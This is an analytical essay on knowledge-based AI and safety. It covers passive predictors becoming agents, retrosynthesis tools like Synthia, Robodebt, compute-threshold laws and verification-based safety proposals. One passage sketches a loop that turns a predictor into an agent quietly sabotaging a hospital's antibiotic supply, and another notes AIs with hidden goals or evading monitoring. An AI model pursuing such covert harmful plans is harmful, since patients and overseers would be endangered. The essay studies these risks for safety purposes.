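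Another commenter pointed out that the world is full of agents, so an accurate model has to include them, and some of these modelled agents might behave differently if they suspected they were in a simulation. Ruthenis suggested leaving people out of the data and modelling only physics or biology. The commenter doubted that anyone could remove the traces of agents from the data, since people choose what to observe and record. Ruthenis also expected a good model to use summaries of people's behaviour instead of simulating them in detail.

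A third worried that someone would combine the finished technique with reinforcement learning to build a much more capable agent. Ruthenis agreed that the key algorithms could be used this way and said researchers should share them only with people they trust. His plan's safety would then depend on keeping the algorithms secret as well as on the model being passive. Writing instructions for enhancing intelligence would also require a deep understanding of the brain, which could help someone damage brains.

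### Why people turn tools into agents

Gwern's essay argues that passive systems won't stay passive, because agents outperform them. One reason is speed. If people take up a fraction $h$ of the time a task needs, then even an infinitely fast AI can speed it up by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{h}$$

If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, the system can never become more than twice as fast while that person stays involved. People may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, the person at first improved the computer's play. From around 2007, according to Gwern, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

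The essay also argues, more originally, that agents are better at *thinking*. A system that can choose what to study, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem will learn more than one that receives a fixed set of examples. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves and became superhuman only after practising against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

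This argument uses the word "action" very broadly. Gwern counts a network as acting when it focuses on one part of a picture, which it can do without pursuing any goal in the outside world. His evidence shows that choosing what to compute or study makes systems more capable, but not that they must have dangerous goals. Bengio and colleagues reply similarly in their 2026 paper. A separate program, whose rules people can inspect, could search databases or run simulations and pass the results to the predictor, as long as training never rewarded the predictor for its effects on the world.

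The economic argument is stronger. Once a system can do an accountant's job, its owner saves money by letting it. Plenty of software stays passive, and nobody seems to want a spreadsheet that acts on its own initiative, but a spreadsheet can't do that job. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are deliberately turning their models into agents because customers want them.

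*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool could recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the tool, which may be better at the job than anyone they could hire. The best plan could therefore be to let the tool act, and it could honestly give this answer without wanting anything.

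Early chatbots show how little work this conversion can take. Their developers used nearly all the training computation to teach a model to predict text, and only a small amount to turn it into an assistant. This is some evidence against Gwern's view that agency is needed for intelligence, but it isn't reassuring about safety. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that passive planners may be largely harmless now but still speed up the arrival of dangerous agents, which could use all the planning ability developed by then. It considers whether we should develop agents sooner and planners more slowly, so that the first powerful agents have less planning ability to use.

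### Byrnes's exchange

In a 2026 online exchange with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, a correspondent suggested training a system with a brain-like understanding of the world, throwing away the part that acts, and querying the rest with older symbolic methods such as search. Byrnes, who has also proposed work on a readable world model, argued that a world model without reinforcement learning can't do much.

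Byrnes answered with the example of Bob, a mathematician who tries a proof strategy that fails and is then less likely to try it on similar problems. Byrnes counts this as reinforcement learning, and thinks people rely on it constantly, both to become experts and to apply their expertise to anything new.

The correspondent replied that people's great advantage over current AI is their ability to form abstractions, which comes from perception. He also argued that a good predictive model is useful without a learned decision-maker. For example, a model that could reliably predict the next 30 seconds of traffic would be very valuable for self-driving cars. The disagreement was partly about terminology, because he counted some methods of learning from rewards as old-fashioned AI. He accepted that a world model needs some form of old-fashioned AI, in this broad sense, to be useful.

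AlphaProof is some evidence for Byrnes's claim, since it became good at proofs by practising and being rewarded for success. His claim would be too strong if it meant that a predictor is useless without rewards, because people can supply the goals and try out its suggestions themselves, though only at human speed.

The correspondent also hoped to improve safety by having people run an agent's plans inside the world model before letting it act, and discard any agent whose plans led to mass deaths. Byrnes asked how people would recognise such a plan. He imagined a learned world model with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections, in which a plan is a list of a few thousand node numbers. He also estimated that a person consults and updates their world model about five times a second, so the system would be far too slow if people had to inspect every step. The correspondent thought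 that deciphering a compact world model would still be much easier than building superintelligence.

Byrnes's last objection was that someone will build the autonomous version anyway. Jeff Bezos made about $250 billion, he noted, so a hundred AIs with the same ability could in principle make $25 trillion in 20 years. He argued that a company that paused to study its world model would lose to one running 100,000 copies at full speed. The correspondent answered that governments could agree to ban research on superintelligence, since human-level AI would already provide most of what people need. This may be the best reply available, but it concedes that passivity isn't enough, because the protection would come from the ban.

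### One question, two systems

We can see what passivity contributes by putting the same question to a weak system and a strong one. Suppose someone wants a hospital to run out of antibiotics and has access to its email and ordering system. They write a short program around a question-answering core:

```
Repeat until the hospital has no antibiotics:
    1. Ask the core which available step would help most.
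    2. Carry out that step.
    3. Add what happened to the next question.
```

The weak core is the rule base from Ada's case. To give it a better chance of succeeding, we add the hospital's stock levels, its pending orders and a rule that cancelling an order for a drug reduces its future stock. The engine derives that cancelling orders would help, and the program cancels them all. The next morning a pharmacist notices and phones the supplier. The rule base has no symbols for pharmacists, suppliers or phones, so it can't derive a response, and with no orders left to cancel, it can't derive any other action.

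The strong core is a very capable predictor with no guardrail. It estimates how likely each possible step is to leave the hospital without antibiotics. It can work out that mass cancellations would alert the pharmacy within a day and that small changes over several months might not. If the pharmacist phones the supplier, the program includes this in its next question and the predictor takes it into account. Like the rule base, the predictor has no desire to harm the hospital. If the first line stated the opposite goal, the same predictor would help keep the hospital supplied.

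To see how much the core matters, suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with the same independent chance of working, and the plan fails if any step fails.

| Chance that each step works | Chance that the whole plan works |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

Every row uses the same program around the core. That program adds danger only to the extent that the core can work out what to do. When a plan is long, making the core more reliable increases the danger faster than it increases the reliability. This calculation doesn't include the possibility that a strong core could recover from failures.

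Passivity still helps somewhat. The predictor has no goals of its own, so it won't resist if somebody stops the program, and an operator who controls access can add a guardrail. An AI that had developed hidden goals would be harder to deal with. But neither protection helps much against an attacker who has their own copy of the predictor and can write the missing program in minutes.

Passivity therefore protects us less the more capable the system is, because adding the program to a strong core produces a strong agent, but adding it to a weak one achieves little. A hand-built knowledge base like Cyc is safe mainly because it is weak and never developed general ability. If language models filled it with accurate rules about how people, companies and computers behave, and someone found a fast way to search them, it would be just as passive, but a program like the one above would get much better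 answers from it.

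## What harm can a rule-based system do without general ability, and do AI laws cover it?

A system can lack general ability and still be very good at one dangerous thing. A program that plans chemical syntheses, for example, might give a poisoner a professional chemist's knowledge. Even a system that does nothing well can do great damage if an institution follows its output, as happened with welfare debts in Australia.

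### Chemistry in 100,000 rules

Chematica is a program that plans how to make a molecule. Bartosz Grzybowski, a Polish chemist, led its development, and the German company Merck KGaA now sells it as Synthia. It works backwards from the molecule the user wants, which chemists call retrosynthesis:

1. The program searches its rules for reactions that could produce the target as their last step.
2. Each of these reactions needs simpler ingredients, which become the new targets.
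3. The program repeats this until a chemist could buy everything that remains.
4. It ranks the complete routes, for instance by their cost.

Szymkuc, who wrote many of the rules, explains in a thesis that each one specifies the part of the molecule that reacts, the neighbouring groups of atoms it can tolerate, and typical conditions. It also lists groups elsewhere in the molecule that would spoil the reaction or need protection from it. The thesis reports more than 60,000 reactions, of which Szymkuc coded about 15,000. *Chematica Synthia*, a University of Strasbourg blog post, gives a higher figure of about 100,000 reaction types, which the team identified by hand over nearly a decade. Allchemy, a similar platform, advertises more than 100,000 expert-coded rules.

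The possible routes multiply at every step, as in any long chain of rules, so the program needs good ways to discard unpromising ones. The Strasbourg post attributes Synthia's success to a combination of machine learning and expert rules, so the system isn't purely hand-written, although people wrote the chemistry in it.

The program's rules produce plans that work in the laboratory. In 2018 Tomasz Klucznik and colleagues, including Grzybowski, reported that chemists had followed its plans for eight molecules and made all eight. Chemists have since carried out several of its plans for complex natural products, and the University of Strasbourg post describes its designs as indistinguishable from those of human experts. The developers chose the molecules for these tests, so the results don't give a general success rate.

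Experts spent years typing in rules for both Synthia and Cyc, but only Synthia succeeded. Chemists already had an exact notation for molecules and can usually state when a reaction will fail, while nobody has anything comparable for common sense. Cyc's failure therefore offers little reassurance about what hand-written rules could do in a field that experts have already described precisely.

### Misuse and safeguards

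A program that can plan how to synthesise a medicine can, in principle, do the same for a poison. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* reports on a meeting of about 50 experts, whose main message on AI was that openly accessible retrosynthesis tools could let people with little knowledge of chemistry make substances that only professionals could make before. The report calls this a clear threat but says the same tools could also speed up the response to an attack.

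The warning is about *openly accessible* tools. Synthia is a commercial product, so its seller, Merck KGaA, can choose customers and record their requests. Grzybowski's group recognised the danger early, and in 2012 published a paper on applying algorithms to a network of known reactions to assess and manage chemical threats. But Merck KGaA does not appear to have explained publicly how Synthia handles a request for a dangerous molecule.

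Explicit rules make some safeguards easy to build. The seller can add a list of forbidden targets that an inspector can read, though a user with their own copy of the program could delete it. Removing the dangerous knowledge is much harder than adding a list, because a reaction rule applies to groups of atoms, and the same rule may help make both a painkiller and a poison.

In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay accepts that people could misuse computational chemistry but considers it very unlikely that an AI-generated chemical agent will ever be more than a theoretical threat. One reason is that designing a weapon involves much more than finding a molecule. This argument is mainly about programs that invent new substances. It applies less directly to a planner, because a user could ask it for a substance already known to be harmful.

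A rough calculation shows why both sides have a point. Suppose an attacker has to clear five independent hurdles, only one of which is planning the chemistry, and has a 10% chance at each. The chance of clearing all five is

$$0.1^5 = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

If software made the planning certain to succeed, the chance would rise tenfold, to 1 in 10,000. The attack would still be very unlikely, but the increase could matter a great deal if there were many would-be attackers or if the other steps were easier. Nobody has published a measurement of the actual increase for Synthia.

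### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government introduced an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, the scheme covered payments going back to 2010–11 and relied heavily on "income averaging". In simplified form, the rule was this:

```
average = yearly income in tax records / 26

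IF    average > income the person declared for a fortnight
AND   the person does not prove what they earned
THEN  the person owes part of that fortnight's benefit
```

Suppose Ben earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses his job. For the remaining 13 fortnights he truthfully declares no income and claims benefits. The rule divides his $26,000 income for the year evenly across all 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 for each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $100 (numbers invented for this example), the rule calculates that he was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights he claimed. It gives him a debt of $5,850, although he owes nothing.

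The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that people earn the same amount all year, which is often untrue of people who need benefits for only part of the year. Similarly, a system can reason correctly from a false allergy record and stop a patient from getting penicillin.

*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* uses a broader count of more than 500,000 victims.

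The royal commission, an independent public inquiry, held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses. The preface to its report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The fault was known while the scheme was running. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the public was criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but the government kept averaging until November 2019. Tribunals repeatedly rejected the method in individual cases during those years, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Some people could not answer the letters because of disability or distress, and the government passed some debts to private collectors.

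Critics of Robodebt found the mistake in its rule and could explain it in a sentence, but they had no power to change it. The case is a useful warning for supporters of explicit knowledge, who argue that people can find and correct mistakes in readable rules. The automated rule repeated its error across the whole country, whereas a caseworker who misunderstood part-year earnings would have harmed only their own clients.

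### Could either kind of harm become a catastrophe?

Robodebt caused enormous harm, but part of it was reversible. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero. A similar error would be catastrophic if the system controlled something far more dangerous and the error took effect before anyone could check it.

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The system had no general ability and no goals, and it was wrong about what its satellites had detected. If its designers had had it launch a retaliatory strike automatically, it could have started a nuclear war.

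A chemical planner could cause a catastrophe only if planning were the main obstacle for attackers and hostile users could access the tool without effective checks. They would also need to produce and use enough of the substance to harm very many people. A chemical doesn't copy itself, so more harm generally requires more material. A rule-based tool that gave comparable help with a pathogen or a self-spreading computer program would be more worrying, because one success could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

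Both cases are consistent with the claim that modelling knowledge explicitly does not by itself produce dangerously capable AI. Robodebt's power came from the government, and there is no evidence that Synthia gives its users the power to cause a catastrophe. But Synthia shows that a system's narrowness is a poor reason to assume it is safe. Assessors should look at what the knowledge is about and how much it helps the most dangerous plausible user. When the rules make decisions, how quickly people can overrule them matters more.

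### Which rule-based systems count as AI in Europe?

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its definition of an AI system has applied since 2 February 2025. The definition's main condition is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". According to the Act's introductory text, the techniques for doing this include logic- and knowledge-based approaches as well as machine learning.

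The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), adopted on 29 July 2025, list knowledge bases, inference engines and expert systems as covered. Their examples include early medical expert systems that draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms, so MYCIN would probably count as AI under the Act.

The guidelines exclude "basic data processing", in which software follows fixed human instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling. They also exclude simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's. Robodebt's averaging rule looks much more like these examples than like an expert system. If a European government ran the same scheme, it could probably argue that the software wasn't AI.

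The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reclaim them. A learned model doing Robodebt's job would therefore face strict requirements that a simpler and worse method might escape. These requirements do not yet apply, even to systems that count as AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

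It is also unclear which rule-based systems the Act covers. It excludes systems that carry out operations automatically using rules "defined solely by natural persons". Ada's allergy rule seems to fit this exclusion, since people wrote it and a hospital could let it cancel prescriptions automatically. But the engine that applies the rule also draws logical conclusions from encoded knowledge, which the guidelines treat as a sign of AI. One paragraph of the guidelines includes search methods, while another excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves. The guidelines also mention "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the medical expert systems they include.

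Lawyers noticed the problem when the Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) called their treatment of knowledge-based approaches unclear. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The answer may make little difference to most developers, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

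### Laws about general-purpose models

Lawmakers who worry about catastrophe have mostly written separate rules for models with general ability. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. As passed in 2024, the Act defines these as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Stricter duties apply to those with "systemic risk". *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that this group includes models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded that threshold by the end of 2028. The Commission can also add models trained with fewer operations to the group if they are capable enough.

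California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, covers models that are designed for general use and trained on broad data with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Their developers must publish information about the models and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

SB 53 counts expert-level help with making a chemical weapon as a catastrophic risk only when the help comes from a model above the law's training-compute threshold, so it wouldn't apply if Synthia gave the same help. Other laws might apply, since countries restrict chemical weapons and many dangerous chemicals no matter how someone planned the synthesis.

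A third set of lines appears in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

| Rule | Training operations | What applies above the line |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | $10^{22}$ | Monitoring and prior approval |
| MIRI's draft treaty | $10^{24}$ | A ban |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Duties for models with systemic risk |
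| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Transparency and incident reporting |

A hand-built knowledge base falls far below all of these thresholds. Strictly speaking, its training computation is zero, because people typed the knowledge in. Even if we generously count a million operations for checking and storing each of Cyc's 30 million assertions, the total is $3 \times 10^{13}$. That is about 300 million times smaller than the lowest threshold in the table and more than three trillion times smaller than California's.

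### A treaty that could reach symbolic AI

The draft treaty is the only one of these documents that tries to deal with a powerful AI that needs little computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips, limit training and restrict some research. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. In about a week, 16 H100s could do enough training computation to require monitoring under the treaty, but they would need about two years to reach the amount it bans.

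The treaty's training limits apply only to neural networks, because it defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, and parameters as the settings that control how information moves through a neural network. Running a program like EURISKO, which rewrites its own rules, therefore wouldn't count as training, no matter how long it ran.

The treaty's research restrictions are broader. They cover machine learning and "other artificial intelligence paradigms", and the accompanying notes name several that the coalition might restrict later. One is GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), another name for symbolic AI. The coalition would restrict research in such a field only if the research seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A technical body would then classify the work as either controlled, meaning monitored, or banned.

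Scher and colleagues give two reasons for a treaty to include approaches other than machine learning. If it banned only machine learning, developers might look for a method that its definitions didn't cover. An alternative to deep learning would also probably need far less computation, so counting chips would no longer reveal who was using it.

Most knowledge modelling would remain legal under the treaty, which permits and encourages research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis and drug discovery, provided it doesn't advance general ability. A hospital's ontology would be exempt, and Synthia probably would be too. The treaty is much more likely to restrict Ruthenis's plan for a powerful world model in readable code, because that model is meant to describe the whole world well enough to help design new technology. Such a project would also be the hardest kind to detect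 if it didn't need many chips.

The treaty would permit Synthia because it aims to prevent superintelligence rather than every misuse of technology. It is only a proposal, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will to adopt it. They also acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it could cover a spellchecker. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presented the treaty as an example of what governments could agree to.

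### Is compute a sound dividing line?

Counting operations is useful in practice because developers can estimate the number before training begins, but can test a model's abilities only once it exists. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using a threshold to select models for closer examination, then updating it and adding other measures over time. They don't treat the threshold as a measure of danger by itself.

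A fixed compute threshold can miss capable models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Some of those models set new records. If SB 53's threshold is the only test, the law doesn't treat any of the models below it as frontier models.

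"Most" leaves room for exceptions. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figure includes training after the initial stage, and calls it very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters. Another user replied that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded $10^{26}$. So a threshold might catch the best models at a given time but miss slightly weaker ones that are already dangerous.

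The number of operations has become less informative for two main reasons. One is that training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ operations today, enough to reach the treaty's ban, would take about $10^{22}$ in four to five years, and its developers could then train it without telling anyone. This is why the treaty restricts research as well as training.

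The other reason is that some kinds of training, particularly reinforcement learning after the initial training on text, add far more ability per operation than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for one of OpenAI's o1 models used less than 10% as much computation as the initial training of GPT-4o. Similarly, in Kaplan's data, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

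Lowering the training-compute threshold would help for a while. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations since June 2026. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on $10^{26}$ alone had left an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

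A lower line also covers more companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the technology investor David Sacks objects to a draft US bill that sets its line at $10^{25}$, arguing that it would eventually apply to most of Silicon Valley and damage startups. As training gets cheaper, any fixed line will cover more developers, while the most efficient ones can reach the same abilities and stay below it.

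These problems concern learned models, whose abilities have some connection with computation, but for hand-written knowledge there is almost no connection. Synthia's abilities came from years of chemists' work, which can't be measured by counting operations, so lowering the compute threshold a thousandfold wouldn't bring it any closer to regulation. A compute threshold therefore excludes knowledge bases without giving any evidence that they are safe, which has to come from what they can do.

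Hybrid systems are harder to classify. A learned model might become much better at chemistry by consulting a rule-based planner, while the number of operations used to train it would stay the same. Regulators would notice the change only if they tested the model and the planner together.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also argues against relying on a single number, such as how well a model predicts text. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic would instead test a finished model's abilities, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much it contributes to building its successors, and would place outside evaluators inside the companies. The test of abilities would also work for a system like Synthia, because it doesn't depend on whether the knowledge came from training or from a chemist. It would not have flagged Robodebt as dangerous, because Robodebt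 had hardly any abilities to test.

To cover harm from rule-based systems, a law needs to regulate the decision instead of the technology. Australia's Federal Court found Robodebt unlawful in 2019 without having to decide whether it was AI. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that the royal commission's 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making. Its remit could cover decisions made by a learned model, an expert system or a spreadsheet formula.

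## Could explicit knowledge make advanced AI safer?

A law that discouraged explicit knowledge modelling would also discourage work that some safety researchers want more of. They think written-down knowledge could help people understand a learned model, check what it does, or even replace it.

### Labels for an AI's own world model

Steven Byrnes's proposal addresses a problem he raised in the exchange about deciphering world models, where an AI's plan was just a list of a few thousand node numbers. He expects future AI systems to keep extending their own world models until these fill terabytes and include ideas no person has ever had, with nothing labelled. He therefore wants researchers to build a second world model that people can read, which would work a bit like a dictionary for the AI's model. He wants it to be as large and accurate as possible, and available for anyone to use.

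Byrnes's 2022 funding pitch, *A better open-source human-legible world-model*, describes an interface with readable entries on one side and the contents of the learned model on the other. A tool would have to match them up. Here is how that might work for Ada's antibiotics, with invented node numbers:

```
Readable model                     Learned model
penicillin   is a   beta-lactam    node 5107  linked to  node 88
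amoxicillin  is a   beta-lactam    node 6230  linked to  node 88
mould       makes   penicillin     node 41    linked to  node 5107
```

1. The tool looks for the same pattern of links on both sides. Two drugs share a link to beta-lactam, and two nodes share a link to node 88, so node 88 may represent beta-lactams.
2. It uses other links to tell similar entries apart. Only penicillin has a link to mould, so node 5107 is probably penicillin and node 6230 amoxicillin.
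3. Researchers test the match on facts the tool hasn't used. For example, the learned model should predict harm if someone with a beta-lactam allergy takes the drug at node 6230.
4. If the predictions are wrong in some area, the tool tries a different match there.

Byrnes takes some hope from machine translation, because programs have learned to translate between languages without paired sentences. But he expects the match to be fuzzy. Some entries will correspond to several nodes, and some entries and nodes will have no counterpart. He sees only a faint chance that anyone could use the match to prove what an AI is trying to do.

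He had earlier suggested paying Cycorp to release Cyc for this purpose. Cyc has a separate symbol for each meaning of a word, such as the Quaker sense of "friend", so its labels are less ambiguous than English. Gwern objected that language models could already produce such knowledge, citing the knowledge graph that West and colleagues got from GPT-3. He guessed that buying Cycorp would cost about $25 million and thought researchers could do a lot with that money using existing models.

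Byrnes was willing to use machine-written knowledge but doubted that its labels would be clear enough. GPT-3's graph supports his doubt, since its entries were short English phrases with no fixed meanings. But today's models should be much better at picking the right meaning from a list. Gwern's objection is therefore a good reason not to pay people to write another Cyc, but not a reason to do without a readable world model.

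In a January 2026 revision of his research wish list, Byrnes gives the project three stars out of five. He sees a roughly 50% chance that even an excellent readable model would go unused or be only slightly better than a mediocre one. The dictionary would cover only ideas people already have, but a dangerous plan might depend on a new one. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth is more optimistic about new concepts. He compares them to snow for someone who grew up in a desert and has no concept of it but could easily learn one.

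### Proving that an AI is safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to go further and prove that an AI will stay within set limits. Their design has three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI produced a given output.
- **Safety specification:** a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the risk.

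The AI itself can be a neural network that nobody understands. Suppose one controls a pump that gives Ada a dose of some drug every hour. In the world model, her body clears half of the drug in an hour, so a dose $d_t$ changes the amount in her blood from $x_t$ to

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t}{2} + d_t$$

The specification is that the amount never exceeds 8 units, and the pump can't give more than 4 units at once. If Ada has at most 8 units now, she will have at most $8/2 + 4 = 8$ in an hour. The same argument applies to every later hour, so she stays within the limit whatever doses the network chooses.

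But Ada may have weak kidneys that clear only a quarter of the drug each hour. If the network keeps choosing the largest dose, the amount will climb towards 16 units, twice the limit. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a patient with healthier kidneys.

Dalrymple and colleagues would put this uncertainty into the world model, which could allow for any clearance between a quarter and a half. The verifier would have to show that Ada is safe across the whole range. The largest dose would then have to fall to 2 units, because $\frac{3}{4} \times 8 + 2 = 8$. The model can treat people's behaviour the same way, including everything a nurse might do without predicting which action the nurse will choose. This makes the guarantee more trustworthy, but the pump is less useful to patients who could safely have had more.

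A world model may also be wrong in ways its builders didn't allow for. If the chance of this is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the chance that the specification holds for $n$ steps is at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and hourly steps, this guarantees about 97.6% for a day but only about 0.016% for a year. The pump might do much better, but the proof wouldn't show it.

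Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write them as readable programs, which experts then audit. This is still explicit knowledge modelling, but the writing is automated. The main difficulty is likely to be making accurate predictions.

### What the proof leaves out

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that strong guarantees of this kind are out of reach for the most worrying threats, because proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. His example was the Perseverance Mars rover, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in part of its landing system. The proof didn't cover a broken transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so removing all software failures would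 cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Living things are much harder to model than a lander. Dickson thinks we would have to simulate years of a new virus's effects on a human body to predict precisely whether it would harm people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation of the virus would also have to start from detailed data about the body. Google's map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at that resolution would take up about a million times as much.

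Even with a perfect proof about Ada's pump, the hospital would still have to confirm that the pump on the ward matches the one in the proof and that nobody has tampered with it.

One reader thought Dickson had attacked an exaggerated version of the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Its designers could give it a list of forbidden sequences and prove that it refuses them, without simulating a human body. But their paper also discusses limiting the general risk of harmful uses, and Dickson's objection to that is strong, because a list can't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has thought of.

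The discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* includes a software example of this problem. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. Each message the program sends might be normal, so the proof would have to cover every way normal messages could cause trouble anywhere on the internet.

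Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied that people don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. He thought it would be harder to build the world model and write the specification, and theorem provers don't do either.

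Omohundro wants to protect computers and other infrastructure from AI attacks, which is also a narrower goal than proving that an advanced AI will behave well. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but denies that doing so can substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks people who used only verified software would fall behind those who used general AI.

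### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI. Under its first director, David Dalrymple, the programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing a power grid, with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

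The plan changed because AI improved faster than ARIA had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled a competition for teams to develop specialised AI because he expected ordinary leading models to gain many of the same abilities soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for that work into tools for modelling and verification.

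ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical systems because, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This weakens the case for a gatekeeper, since an attacker who can use the same AI without one will do so.

Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he remains an adviser. According to the new programme thesis, from May 2026, timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann instead wants large groups of AI agents to write software along with proofs that it works, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier American programme showed that formally verified components could resist sustained attacks, even on a helicopter with people aboard, but writing the proofs took a great deal of labour. Dalrymple's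 favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

The programme still involves a lot of knowledge modelling. Ammann wants a common language for describing systems that combine software, physical movement and chance. The tools would also include a database that can require a proof before accepting a new entry. As AI takes over the proofs, people will mostly need to check the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore paying for tools that show them missing cases and hidden assumptions.

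ARIA attributes the change to fast progress and poor prospects for agreement, not to Dickson's objections. But the new plan is much closer to what he thought formal verification could achieve. It could make society harder to attack with AI, which is valuable, but it wouldn't guarantee that a powerful AI is safe.

The programme ends in late 2027.

### An AI written as ordinary code

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon, of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, would rather replace the unreadable network. In 2024 they proposed "constructability", in which learned models write a new AI as plain code. The process would go roughly like this:

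1. Developers keep a powerful coding model in a closed environment, because they can't be sure it is safe.
2. The model proposes a small change to the new AI's code, such as a function that loads a dishwasher.
3. People and other AI systems review the change, test it and try it in a simulation.
4. If it passes, they add it to the code and the model proposes another.
5. Developers release only the finished code, and the coding model stays in the closed environment.

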